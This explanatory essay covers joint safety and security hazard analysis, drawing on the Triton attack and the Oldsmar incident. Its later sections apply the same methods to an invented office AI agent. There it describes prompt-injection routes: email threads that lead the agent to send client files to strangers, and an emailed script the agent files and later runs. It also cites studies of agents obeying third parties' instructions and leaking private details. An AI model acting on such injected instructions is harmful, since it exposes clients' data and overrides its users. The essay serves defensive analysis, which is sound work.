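| Close water valve | | When the catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | |
| Open catalyst valve | | When the water valve is closed | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | |
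| Close catalyst valve | When the water valve is closed | | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | Before the valve is fully closed |

Each entry becomes a rule for the design. For example, the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.

In the last step, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which are ways a dangerous command could come about. The computer might open the catalyst valve without cooling because a sensor wrongly reports that the water valve is open, or because a programmer put two steps in the wrong order. A correct command can also fail to take effect, for instance if the water valve sticks.

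William Young and Nancy Leveson extended the method to attacks under the name STPA-Sec. The losses, control structure and table of dangerous commands stay the same, but in the last step analysts add deliberate causes to the accidental ones. An intruder might forge the signal that the water valve is open, change the order of the steps in the program, or send the command to open the catalyst valve directly.

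Young and Leveson argue that engineers can change their own system but have little control over who attacks it. For example, a mechanical lock that keeps the catalyst valve shut until water is flowing prevents the burst whether the false signal came from a broken sensor or an intruder, so the engineers don't need to know which is more likely. Analysts using STPA-Sec, like those using Security PHA Review, take a dangerous event that could happen by accident and check whether someone could cause it on purpose. But they can also start from events in which nothing has failed, so they may find dangers that an accident file omits.

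The control structure leaves out most of the equipment that carries commands and measurements. A later version, STPA-SafeSec, adds a second diagram of the devices and network connections, and links each command and signal to the parts that carry it. The analysts can then set security requirements for particular parts. For the reactor, they might require that nobody can alter the water valve's position signal on its way to the computer. If a network switch on that route has a known vulnerability, the diagram shows that it could lead to a burst. A similar vulnerability in a switch that serves only the office printers would be much less urgent to fix. STPA-SafeSec also covers accidents and attacks in one analysis, so a team can see where a single change would prevent both.

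The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes largely from its developers and their colleagues. Thomas describes a device that measures blood gases, for which an older analysis had listed 75 causes of accidents. A student using STPA found 175 with less effort, including nine scenarios that had led to the most serious class of product recall. The nine scenarios are better evidence than the total, because a longer list may contain more unlikely or overlapping causes. These comparisons were also about accidents, so they don't show how well STPA-Sec finds attacks.

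### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering for infrastructure that a skilled saboteur might attack. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes it as a way to help utilities identify their most essential processes. A HAZOP team lists hundreds of possible accidents, whereas a team using this method picks the few that would harm the organisation most.

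In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) tell the team to assume that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the equipment, and has enough money, tools and engineering help. The team therefore spends no time at this point on whether anyone could get in or would want to.

The method has four phases. First, the team lists disastrous events, removes those that nobody could cause through a computer, and ranks the rest by severity. Second, it maps the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in the worst events. Third, it works out exactly how an attacker would cause each event and what they would need to know or obtain. Fourth, it looks for changes that would make each event impossible to cause through computers alone.

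The ranking uses a weighted score. In an example for electricity companies, the team gives each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria:

points = 3 × area affected + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth of the attack + 2 × loss of confidence in the system + 2 × danger to people + cost

The highest possible total is 70. An organisation can change the weights, for instance to put the danger to people first.

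Freeman and colleagues illustrate the score with an accident. A power plant lost electricity to its control system while it was being commissioned. Neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost $30 million in income. The team gave the event

3 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 = 38 points,

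or 54% of the maximum.

Here an accident shows what kind of damage an attacker might aim for. Freeman and colleagues recommend looking at human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters because a team that thinks only of familiar cyberattacks may miss subtler sabotage. But the score measures only harm, so two accidents with 38 points each could differ greatly in how hard they would be to repeat on purpose. The team doesn't examine that difficulty until the third phase.

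For the reactor, the team would start with the burst and work backwards. To raise the pressure, the attacker must stop the water and keep the catalyst flowing, without the operator noticing or the safety system acting. The team would then ask where the attacker could change each controller's program, which supplier has access to it, and who holds the drawings that show how the valves work. Freeman and colleagues warn that reports on mechanical failures can be especially useful to a saboteur, and that the team needs to protect its own findings from the start.

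In the final phase, the team favours physical changes. In the simplest example, a computer controls the pump that fills a tank. To prevent an attacker from overfilling it, engineers add a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. For the reactor, the change might again be a relief valve. If no such change is practical, the team looks for ways to detect an attack, contain it or recover faster, but an attacker could still cause the event.

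Security PHA Review would probably lead to the same relief valve with less work, because the plant's hazard analysis already lists the accident. The Idaho method takes more effort for each event but traces the route an attacker would follow, including through suppliers. It is also better suited to attacks on many sites at once, such as reprogramming the same device at hundreds of substations, which could cause far more disruption than an accident at any one of them.

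### What the standards require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. According to *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, the 2016 edition added two requirements. The plant's owner must have a security risk assessment that identifies the safety system's vulnerabilities, and the system's design must provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

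exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System* explains that the assessment must describe the devices involved, which can include the ordinary control system and anything else connected to the safety system. It must also describe the threats that could exploit the devices' vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks on hardware and programs. Before treating the reactor's safety controller as secure, an engineer would also have to examine the computers that can send it data or change its settings.

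The standard refers readers to three other documents for the details of how to do this. They total 479 pages, and *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* criticises them for giving no concise guidance on these requirements.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Marszal and McGlone explain that engineers must divide the control system into zones, assess the risk, and choose a security level for each zone and for the connections between zones. Of the four levels, Marszal writes that level 1 protects against casual exposure, level 2 against someone with simple means and generic skills, and level 4 against a highly motivated attacker with specialist skills and extensive resources.

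A security level is a list of required features, such as separating the control network from other networks. It doesn't give the probability that an attack will fail, whereas a safety system's reliability rating gives a range of probabilities that the system will fail when the plant needs it. Engineers therefore can't multiply by a security level in the reactor's layer of protection analysis to get a new accident rate.

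A zone's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any category of requirements. Marszal and McGlone list seven categories, including control over who can log in and restrictions on where data can flow. A zone that reaches level 3 in six of them and level 2 in the seventh counts as level 2.

The series requires two kinds of risk assessment, and Marszal and McGlone find it confusing that both have the same name. The high-level assessment identifies which accidents an attack could cause and how bad they would be. The detailed assessment examines the specific equipment models and software versions in the control system, which they think engineers in any other field would call a design review. They offer Security PHA Review as a way to do the high-level assessment. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* is a technical report on using IEC 62443 with the general safety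 standard IEC 61508. It recommends that safety and security engineers work together from the earliest design stage.

Security PHA Review also uses the accident file to choose security levels. Each accident that an intruder could cause gets a level based on its severity, and the zone takes the highest level among its accidents. For example, a possible burst might raise the reactor's whole zone to level 4 if there is no relief valve. Once a suitable valve is fitted, the burst no longer counts, and the zone's level depends on the next most severe accident that an intruder could cause.

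## Where the joined analysis failed in industrial plants

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to break into the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Triton was the first publicly known malware built for such a system. The attackers could rewrite the safety controllers only because the plant's staff were already breaking a rule. When the attackers accidentally caused a shutdown, engineers blamed faulty equipment and restarted the plant.

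### The shutdowns in June and August

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. Petro Rabigh runs a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, with Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The attackers got into Petro Rabigh's office network through a badly configured firewall no later than May 2017. By 29 May they had stolen administrator passwords and installed a back door on a computer that engineers use to program the safety controllers.

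On 2 June the attackers deployed an early version of Triton. Within minutes, one controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down for a week. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the investigation, which covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned.

The later investigators and the manufacturer disagree about that conclusion. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), the incident responder Julian Gutmanis calls the June inquiry insufficient. Schneider replied that the customer had removed the controller's processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could confirm only that they worked. Schneider also says it wasn't at the plant in June, but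 E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests there.

The attackers kept their access for two more months. On the evening of Friday 4 August, when few staff were on duty, six controllers shut the plant down. It stayed closed for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

Even then, the plant first described the problem as mechanical. Gutmanis told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the plant wanted a security analyst on the phone just to make sure nothing was wrong. When he asked for details, he heard about strange logins. His team traced the changes in the controllers to an engineering computer that someone had been operating from outside the company. They found Triton on that computer, disguised as Schneider's program for reading the controllers' logs.

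Triton could read and replace the code in a safety controller. The attackers could have used it to stop the controllers from reacting to dangerous conditions, including a leak of poisonous hydrogen sulphide. They probably didn't mean to cause either shutdown. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, a flaw in the malware set off a safety trip, which led to its discovery. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) note in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that the United States has charged a programmer at a Russian research institute with designing and deploying Triton.

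### The key in the wrong position

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. To change a controller's program, an engineer has to walk to it, turn the key to "program", make the change from the control room, and walk back to turn the key to "run". Darknet Diaries puts the walk at ten minutes. At Petro Rabigh, someone had left the keys on several controllers in the program position, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only those controllers.

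The key works like an enforced rule because Triton couldn't overwrite the controller while the key was in the run position, no matter who sent it. The requirement to turn the key back is an instructed rule, and people broke it. They didn't mean to cause harm, so the violation was accidental in the same sense as an agent's.

Operators could also see the violation. Controllers in program mode set off alarms, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators dismissed them because procedures only required acknowledging the alarms once a day. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) lists instructions from Schneider's installation guides, including never leaving a controller in program mode, keeping the cabinets locked, and putting the safety system on an isolated network. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports that the plant had left the cabinets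 unlocked. According to Gutmanis, the network design was secure on paper, but a poorly configured boundary let the attackers cross from the office network to the one that ran the plant.

An engineer who followed up these alarms would have found the weakness and had a list of the controllers that Triton could overwrite. The attackers made the same list by signalling every controller to find out which were in program mode. The alarms' recall was therefore 100%, but only because the malware couldn't overwrite any other controllers. The lift is unknown, because the public accounts don't give the total number of controllers or the number of keys in the wrong position.

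The alarms were much weaker as a warning. They appeared every day and did not indicate when an attack might come. Other plants may leave keys in the program position for years without being attacked, and an engineer who had predicted an attack from each alarm would nearly always have been wrong.

The attackers couldn't have caused this violation remotely, because someone has to turn the key by hand. They only had to find the opening before anyone closed it, as with the agent that accidentally left password login switched on. If engineers reprogram a controller for one hour a month and always turn the key back, an attacker can rewrite it about 0.14% of the time (1 hour in 730), rather than at any time if they leave the key turned. An attacker who has been in the network for months could still wait for that hour, but would have far less time to experiment.

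Schneider argues that the breach wouldn't have happened if the plant had followed the controller's documentation and the industry's security standards. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence about the key supports the claim.

Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the attack that staff might have observed before the August shutdown, and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice. These included the program-mode alarms and unusual remote logins. The laboratory estimates that the plant could have recognised the attack in less than ten days. But the laboratory's analysts already knew what had happened, while an engineer in July 2017 would have had to pick these signs out of many ordinary alarms and logins.

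### Whether the plant had done a joined analysis

It isn't public whether Petro Rabigh had checked its hazard analysis for accidents that an intruder could cause. Jeffries and colleagues say little is known about the company's response, presumably because of non-disclosure agreements, and they treat the plant's identity as unconfirmed. They recommend layer of protection analysis and mechanical barriers such as relief valves, but don't say whether the plant already had them.

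The Triton attack is not evidence against Security PHA Review or STPA-Sec, because the plant may have done no joined analysis, a poor one, or a good one whose recommendations staff later ignored. Control Engineering reports that the plant installed the affected controllers in 2007, nine years before the international standard for safety systems began to require a security risk assessment, but this timing doesn't establish which of the three happened.

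Either method would probably have led analysts to ask whether an intruder could reprogram the safety controllers. They might then have decided that the key switch prevented this, which would have been correct only until someone forgot to turn a key back.

In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory describe this as a general weakness. They observe that most hazard analysis takes place early in a plant's design and that the methods give little guidance for later operation. They compared six methods, including HAZOP, STPA and layer of protection analysis, with their laboratory's 12 principles for designing systems that can withstand cyberattacks. None of the six covered organisational culture, which would include a habit of clearing the same alarm every day. The laboratory scored other people's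 methods against its own list, so the overall scores mean little, but this gap matches what happened at Petro Rabigh.

### Independent safeguards

In the layer of protection analysis of the reactor, a burst follows a wrongly closed water valve only if the alarm and the safety system both fail. The chance of this is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the two fail independently. If an intruder controls both, each rate becomes 1, and the calculation understates the danger by a factor of 1,000, even though both rates may be accurate for accidents.

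Wright and colleagues recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach digitally, and using ordinary failure rates only for the rest. Suppose the reactor also has a relief valve that fails one time in a hundred. Under this rule, the chance of a burst during an attack is 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, and the valve provides all of the protection.

A safeguard can also be inadequate even if an attacker can't tamper with it. *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (Cormier and Ng, 2018) describes a vessel that could burst if its inlet valve opened too far. The analysts rejected the high-pressure alarm as a safeguard because an attacker could falsify its signal. They also rejected a simple pressure gauge on the vessel, which a hacker could not alter, because nobody watched it all the time. They recommended a relief valve instead.

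At Petro Rabigh, the attackers had also breached the main control system, which came from a different manufacturer. Using two manufacturers can protect a plant against a defect in one company's products, but it doesn't help much if an intruder can reach both systems over the network. Breaching both systems mattered because Triton alone wouldn't have caused a disaster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes American government analysts who point out that disabling a safety system doesn't make a properly working process malfunction. The danger comes from attacking the process at the same time.

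Attackers appear to have disabled the safety settings of a blast furnace at a German steel mill in 2014. *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) describes how the attackers entered the office network through a deceptive email and then moved to the production network. The operators couldn't shut the furnace down, and it suffered serious damage. The German authorities never named the mill, so outsiders can't check the details.

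### Two failures at once

Hazard analysts often set aside accidents that need two unrelated failures at the same time, which they call "double jeopardy". Suppose two pumps supply the reactor's cooling water and either one is enough. Each fails once in ten years and takes a day to repair. Both are out of action at once only if the second fails within a day of the first, before or after, so

overlaps per year ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 2/365 ≈ 0.000055,

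or about one in 18,000 years. An intruder who can reach both pumps can stop them in the same minute.

Leaving out such pairs of failures makes sense when the only concern is accidents. A plant with 300 possible single failures has 44,850 possible pairs, far too many for a team to discuss. Wright and colleagues add that teams may dismiss the failure of very dependable safeguards as unrealistic.

This custom is a problem for Security PHA Review, which looks for attacks only among the accidents already recorded. Wright and colleagues think traditional methods could still work if teams fully developed every scenario, including the unlikely ones they now discard, but the number of pairs makes this impractical. It is easier to start with the burst and ask which combination of commands would cause it, as analysts do with STPA or the Idaho method for finding the worst outcomes.

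An agent's accident log has a similar gap. The firm's email agent might read a payroll file it didn't need in one job and email the wrong outside address in another. Each violation looks minor in the log, but an attacker could ask for both in a single message.

### Past failure rates

A Triconex advertisement played on Darknet Diaries says the systems have run for more than 600 million hours without failing on demand. That record may be a good guide to how often worn or defective parts will stop a controller from working, but it can't show how often someone will try to reprogram one. Before 2017, nobody knew of any malware for safety controllers, so an estimate based on past cases would have put the frequency of such attacks at zero.

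Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also change their methods in response to new defenses. After the discovery at Petro Rabigh, the security team changed passwords and began sending login codes to users' phones. E&E News reports that the attackers then altered the phone numbers in the company's contact lists to capture the codes.

Wright and colleagues conclude that analysts should judge attacks by whether they are feasible rather than how often they are likely to happen. This avoids inventing a number, but engineers can no longer compare the result with the accident rate that the company tolerates, as they do in layer of protection analysis. They therefore have less guidance on when to stop adding safeguards. Some researchers have tried to estimate probabilities for attacks on control systems and electricity grids, but data are scarce and the threats keep changing.

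### Tests on a car battery and a model boat

STPA-Sec avoids several of these problems because it doesn't need failure rates or accident records. But researchers who applied it to a hybrid car's battery management system in 2016 found several limitations. They proposed changes to the method and reported that the changes helped them identify broad attack scenarios.

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, report that one proposal from the battery study was to pay more attention to losses of confidentiality. They used that study's list of prompts, such as "tampered feedback", when they tested three methods on a boat called Revolt. Revolt was a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship, and people still steered it remotely at the time.

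The first method, FMVEA, examined one component at a time for faults and threats, and mostly found problems within those components. STPA with STPA-Sec found more problems in how parts and people interact, such as a boat setting off for a dock that other ships were already using. CHASSIS, which works through ways people might use and misuse a system, was better at finding steps performed in the wrong order. STPA with STPA-Sec took more than 80 hours, as did CHASSIS. The researchers used the methods one after another on the same boat, so what they learned from the first may have helped with the others.

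STPA-Sec missed weaknesses that don't affect how the boat moves. Badly encrypted files, for example, could let someone steal information without changing any command. To fill this gap, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, combined STPA-Sec with five common threat-modelling methods. The table shows how many threats each method added to those STPA-Sec found alone.

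| Added method | What it describes | Extra threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | Where data enters, moves and stays | 5 |
| Misuse cases | How someone could misuse each function | 2 |
| Attack tree | The steps toward an attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business-process model | The sequence of work | 1 |
| Socio-technical model | Who depends on whom for services and information | 0 |

The researchers then used the data-flow diagram to analyse security before they analysed safety. This revealed four more connections that needed protection than their 2018 study had, including those from the cameras to the controllers and from the remote control to the boat's main computer. Tampering with any of them could lead to a dangerous command. The researchers concluded that starting with security finds more safety risks, and recommended analysing security both before and after safety.

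This is weak evidence about the order. The second study also added the data-flow diagram, which the first hadn't used, and mostly the same people were analyzing the same boat a second time. Either difference could explain the four extra findings. The papers have four and three authors and don't state how many people did the analysis. To test the order properly, researchers would need to give separate teams the same methods and vary only which method came first.

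The result is still consistent with the blind spot. Analysts who start with accidents focus on the parts that can cause one, and the earlier diagram left out a mobile data connection that the later one included. An engineer who starts with an agent's accident log could likewise overlook a channel that has never been involved in an accident.

### How defenders have replied

Schneider first replied that the safety controller had worked as designed. Its redundant processors check that they are running the same code, and when that check failed in August, the controllers shut the plant down. This is a fair defence of the equipment, because nobody was hurt and the process stopped before anyone could push it into a dangerous state.

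But the check worked because Triton had a flaw, and the attackers might have corrected it. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do physical damage. A safe shutdown is also expensive, and the one in June looked like an ordinary fault, which helped the attackers stay hidden. Schneider's Peter Martin warned the industry not to conclude that there was no problem just because the equipment had worked.

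The other response has been to revise the methods. Wright and colleagues suggest that a HAZOP team should examine flows of information as well as liquid and gas. For the reactor, the team would write down what reading the pressure sensor should give, then ask what would happen if the reading were false, late or missing. They also recommend ranking accidents by severity instead of probability. They describe these changes as a starting point for organisations.

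Altawairqi and Maarek object that STPA-Sec doesn't separate deliberate causes from accidental ones. They combine STPA with a tree that starts from the attacker's aim, splits it into ways of tampering with each part of the control loop, and ends with specific weaknesses and defences. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* builds the analysis around how data moves, to address the same neglect of confidentiality that the boat studies found.

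Companies have adopted such methods more slowly than researchers have proposed them. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance reports that Shell was exploring in 2019 how to add cyberattacks to its hazard studies. But according to Chemical Processing's *Why Cybersecurity Belongs in Every Process Hazard Analysis*, which covered an industry session in April 2026, many plants still treat process safety and cybersecurity as separate disciplines.

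### Oldsmar and the opposite mistake

Officials may have made the opposite mistake in Oldsmar, Florida, by treating an accident at a water treatment plant as an attack. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had gained remote access to the plant's computer and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor moving and quickly changed the setting back. The case became a standard example of an attack on public infrastructure.

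Two years later, Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said it hadn't been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. Both explanations remain possible, but Oldsmar is no longer good evidence of an attack.

A limit on the highest setting the control system accepts would stop both a careless employee and an intruder. But the label "accident" or "attack" matters a great deal to someone studying whether accidents predict attacks.

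Two incidents at Petro Rabigh, in June and August, affected the same kind of safety controller. Both were part of one attack, so the case shows only that an early attempt can precede a later one. Taken at face value, however, the plant's records would have shown an accident in June and an attack in August, as if the accident had given two months' warning.

Recording a few attacks as accidents can make the two look correlated when they are unrelated. Suppose a company has 100 components, accidents happen in 10 of them, and attackers later strike 10. If accidents and attacks are unrelated, one component on average will be in both groups, for a lift of 1. Now suppose that in three of the other attacked components, someone recorded the attackers' first attempt as an accident. The accident list grows to 13 components, four of which attackers struck. The lift is now (4/13) / (10/100), or about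 3, even though the real accidents did not predict the attacks.

Mistakes like the one suspected at Oldsmar can also make accidents and attacks seem to cluster around the same setting. This happens when operators often mistype that setting and an investigator records one of the slips as an attack.

Investigators can correct such records only if the evidence survives. At Petro Rabigh, much of it disappeared in June when someone disconnected the processors, and in August the attackers deleted their tools from the engineering computer after the responders had found them. If the firm's email agent sends a file to a stranger, restarting the agent and trying again could also destroy evidence. The operator should first save everything the model had read, because that text may include a planted instruction.

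## Testing an agent's accidental violation for use by an attacker

Plant engineers take each accident in their files and ask whether an intruder could cause it. A firm can ask the same about each violation in its agent's log. It can also work backward from the outcomes it fears most, which may reveal dangers that aren't in the log.

### An invented office assistant

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent reads mail and files, and it can send messages, delete files and run scripts (short programs that staff have written). This example and all its figures are invented.

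Over six months the agent completes 20,000 jobs, or runs. An engineer goes through the log and finds three kinds of accidental violation:

- In 410 runs, the agent opened a file of credentials (usernames and passwords) that it didn't need. This usually happened after a script failed and the agent looked for the reason.
- In 24 runs, it deleted a whole folder after a member of staff vaguely asked it to clean up.
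- In 3 runs, it sent a client's file to an outside address that it had found in an email thread. Each time, somebody in the thread had mentioned another person who might need the file, such as an adviser at the client's bank.

The credentials would come first if the engineer sorted the log by count, while sorting by complaints would probably put the deleted folders first, because staff notice missing folders quickly. The client files would come last or nearly last either way.

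### Four questions about each violation

The engineer instead asks four questions about each kind of violation, and replays each one 200 times in a copy of the firm's system.

| | Client file sent out | Folder deleted | Credentials read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the place the trigger came from? | Anyone who can email the firm | Staff only | Clients, who can send a spreadsheet that makes a script fail |
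| Does it recur when the situation is replayed? | 30 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| What would an outsider gain? | A client's tax records | Nothing, except for a saboteur | Nothing from the reading alone; passwords if the contents get out |
| Does any enforced rule stand in the way? | No, the mail server accepts any address | Yes, deleted files stay for 30 days in a bin that the agent can't empty | Partly, the accounting system accepts these passwords only from office computers |

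The client-file violation is the rarest in the log but the most urgent to fix, because a stranger can trigger it, the result is valuable to an attacker, and nothing blocks it.

The deleted folders are mainly a nuisance to staff. Before dismissing the problem, the engineer should check whether an outsider could deliver the same request by another route, such as a client's email. If the agent ignores the emailed request in all 200 replays, the true rate at which it obeys could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The bin therefore protects the firm more reliably than the test result does.

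The credentials are harder to judge. An outsider can easily cause the agent to read them, but would still have to get them out and use them from inside the office. The firm's safety depends largely on the rule about office computers, so the engineer should check whether anything could bypass it.

### Who is speaking, and through which channel

An outsider can get an agent to follow instructions without writing anything that looks like an attack. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added everyday hazards to tasks in a set of simulated apps and tested 16 models. In one task, the agent must change a password to one the user has chosen, but a contact has emailed to suggest a different one. When several hazards were present together, agents followed instructions like the contact's in 46.2% of the runs where the message reached them, but followed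 instructions planted in a record and addressed to whoever read it in only 19.5%.

The contact in such a task has no right to change the user's request but may mean no harm. A thief posing as the contact could write the same email. The trigger for the client-file violation, a polite mention of somebody at the bank, is much more like the contact's email than like a planted command, so a filter trained to catch planted commands might miss it.

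The channel that carries the instructions can also matter. Instructions planted in an email made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they had otherwise passed, compared with 24.3% for instructions planted in a text message. For instructions from a contact, the rates were almost the same, at 46.8% for email and 46.0% for text messages. Lia and Dipta's planted instructions reached the agent in only 56% of runs, so the engineer also has to check that the agent read the text in each replay.

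### What to keep and what to change in a replay

Replaying the original thread unchanged shows whether the agent would repeat its mistake. An attacker would write a different thread, so the engineer also needs to know which part of the original led to the mistake.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of agents' failures this way. For each failure, a language model proposed a cause, and a program built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the subject, data or file format. For instance, if an agent had analysed a spreadsheet and then stopped without saving its report, a new task might ask for a report from a database.

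They tested 119 explanations, 94 of them on at least three new tasks. For 48 of those 94 (51%), the error didn't recur in any new task. For 20 (21%), it recurred in at least two-thirds of them, and the other 26 fell in between. The errors were failures at ordinary work rather than rule violations, and a language model judged whether the same error had recurred. Still, the results suggest that an engineer's first explanation of an accident will often be wrong, or true of only one task.

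The new tasks can be faulty too. Huang and colleagues rejected 349 candidate tests because a reference solution failed or doing nothing was enough to pass. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the remaining tests, most often because an agent could get credit without doing the intended work.

For the client file, the engineer writes 20 threads that, like the original, mention another person and give an outside address, but changes the clients, files, names and wording. The engineer runs each thread 10 times, which makes the 200 replays in the table.

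### From 3 in 20,000 to 30 in 200

The rate in the log is 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. An attacker who makes 20 independent tries at that rate has a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once. In the replays the rate is 30 in 200, or 15%, which raises that chance to 96%.

The log's rate is a thousand times lower because it also depends on how often the agent meets such a thread, whereas an attacker can supply one on every try. If the agent sends the file 15% of the time when it meets such a thread, three violations suggest that about 20 of the 20,000 runs contained one.

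With 200 replays and a measured rate of 15%, the true rate probably lies between 11% and 21%, which would put the chance of at least one violation in 20 tries between 90% and 99%. The assumption that the tries are independent matters more than this uncertainty. The table shows two ways the 30 violations could have been spread over the 20 threads, and what each would mean for an attacker who doesn't know which threads work.

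| Spread of the 30 violations | Attacker sends one thread 20 times | Attacker writes 20 different threads |
|---|---|---|
| Every thread works 15% of the time | 96% | 96% |
| Three threads always work and 17 never do | 15% | 96% |

In the second row, repeating a failed message is useless, but rewriting it is as effective as before. An attacker who has already found a thread that works needs only one try. So the engineer should record results for each thread separately, because the total of 30 doesn't show this difference.

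Real agents may be closer to the second row. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and 68% of the runs succeeded. If every run had the same 68% chance of success, we would expect the agent to succeed all eight times on about seven tasks and fail all eight times on almost none. Instead, it always succeeded on 77 and always failed on 28. The study measured task success, not rule violations, but it shows how much an agent's results can depend on the task rather than on luck.

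The 96% is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who varies the message, but it may be far too high for one who doesn't. Even 15% is 50 times the figure estimated from the log.

### A path that is not in the log

The four questions start from violations, so the engineer can't use them to find an attack made entirely of permitted steps. To look for one, the engineer works backwards from the worst outcome for the firm, the theft of every client's records.

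An attacker would need something to read all the records and send them out. The agent could email them, but staff would probably notice hundreds of outgoing messages. A script could copy them all in a few minutes without using the mail server, so the engineer checks which scripts the agent runs. At the end of each month, the agent runs every script in a folder called Reports.

Next, the engineer asks who can put a file in that folder. The agent files incoming attachments by the email's subject line, so anything attached to an email with the subject "Reports" goes into the Reports folder. A stranger could email a script with that subject, and the agent would file it and run it at the end of the month.

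Neither step breaks a rule, since filing attachments and running the monthly scripts are both part of the agent's job. The log contains many examples of each step but none of the two combined, because no client happened to email a script with that subject.

The path would also get around the rule that seemed to protect the credentials. The stranger's script would run on an office computer, where the accounting system accepts the passwords.

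Checking every combination of steps would take much longer. If the agent has 40 kinds of step, there are 1,560 ordered pairs of different steps, and nearly all of them are harmless. Working backwards, the engineer only had to ask what could carry the records out, which scripts run, and who can add a script.

Harmless steps can also combine to cause harm without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals details of the appointment. Reading the calendar and sending a notice are both part of the agent's job.

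Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure "side-effect amplification". Lia and Dipta give a rough idea of how often testing one hazard at a time would miss a failure. Of the failures they recorded with several hazards present, 18.9% didn't appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. They treat this share as an upper bound.

### Checking for an attack recorded as an accident

The three client-file runs went into the log as accidents because nobody knew of an attacker. But an attacker may have written one of the threads, so the engineer has to find out where the text in each thread came from.

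The most useful evidence comes from outside the agent. The engineer can check who first wrote the address in the thread, whether its domain belongs to the bank, and whether the same address or sentence appears in other clients' mail. The firm can also phone the client, using a number that didn't come from the thread, and ask whether the adviser exists.

Reading a run's record is a poor way to find what caused a violation. Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs from many points and measured how often the agent went on to succeed. The decisive step was the one where its chances of success fell most. They then asked four language models to read the runs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, and the agent's chances hadn't fallen at all at 66% of the steps the models named. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.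 A human reader did little better, as the agent's chances hadn't fallen at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the reader had named.

A small experiment is more reliable. The engineer restarts the agent from just before it reads the suspicious sentence, many times with the sentence and many times without it. If the agent sends the file in 30 of 200 runs with the sentence and in 1 of 200 without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the violation. The engineer then knows which sentence to trace, but not whether its writer meant harm, because an honest client might have written the same words.

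Some runs can't be repeated exactly. Shen and colleagues reconstructed 70 of 94 runs (74%), and the rest failed because programs printed different output each time. An office assistant may be harder to replay than a coding agent because its mailbox and files keep changing. The firm would need to save copies of both at the time of each violation.

### STPA on AI systems

The search for the hidden path used the central idea of STPA, which is to work back from losses to the commands that could cause them. Researchers have applied STPA to systems with machine learning for about a decade, mostly to machines that move. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers. The largest group concerned road vehicles, and others concerned ships and robots. Only five considered security as well as safety. All but two looked only at the system in operation, although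 a learned component's mistake may come from its training data.

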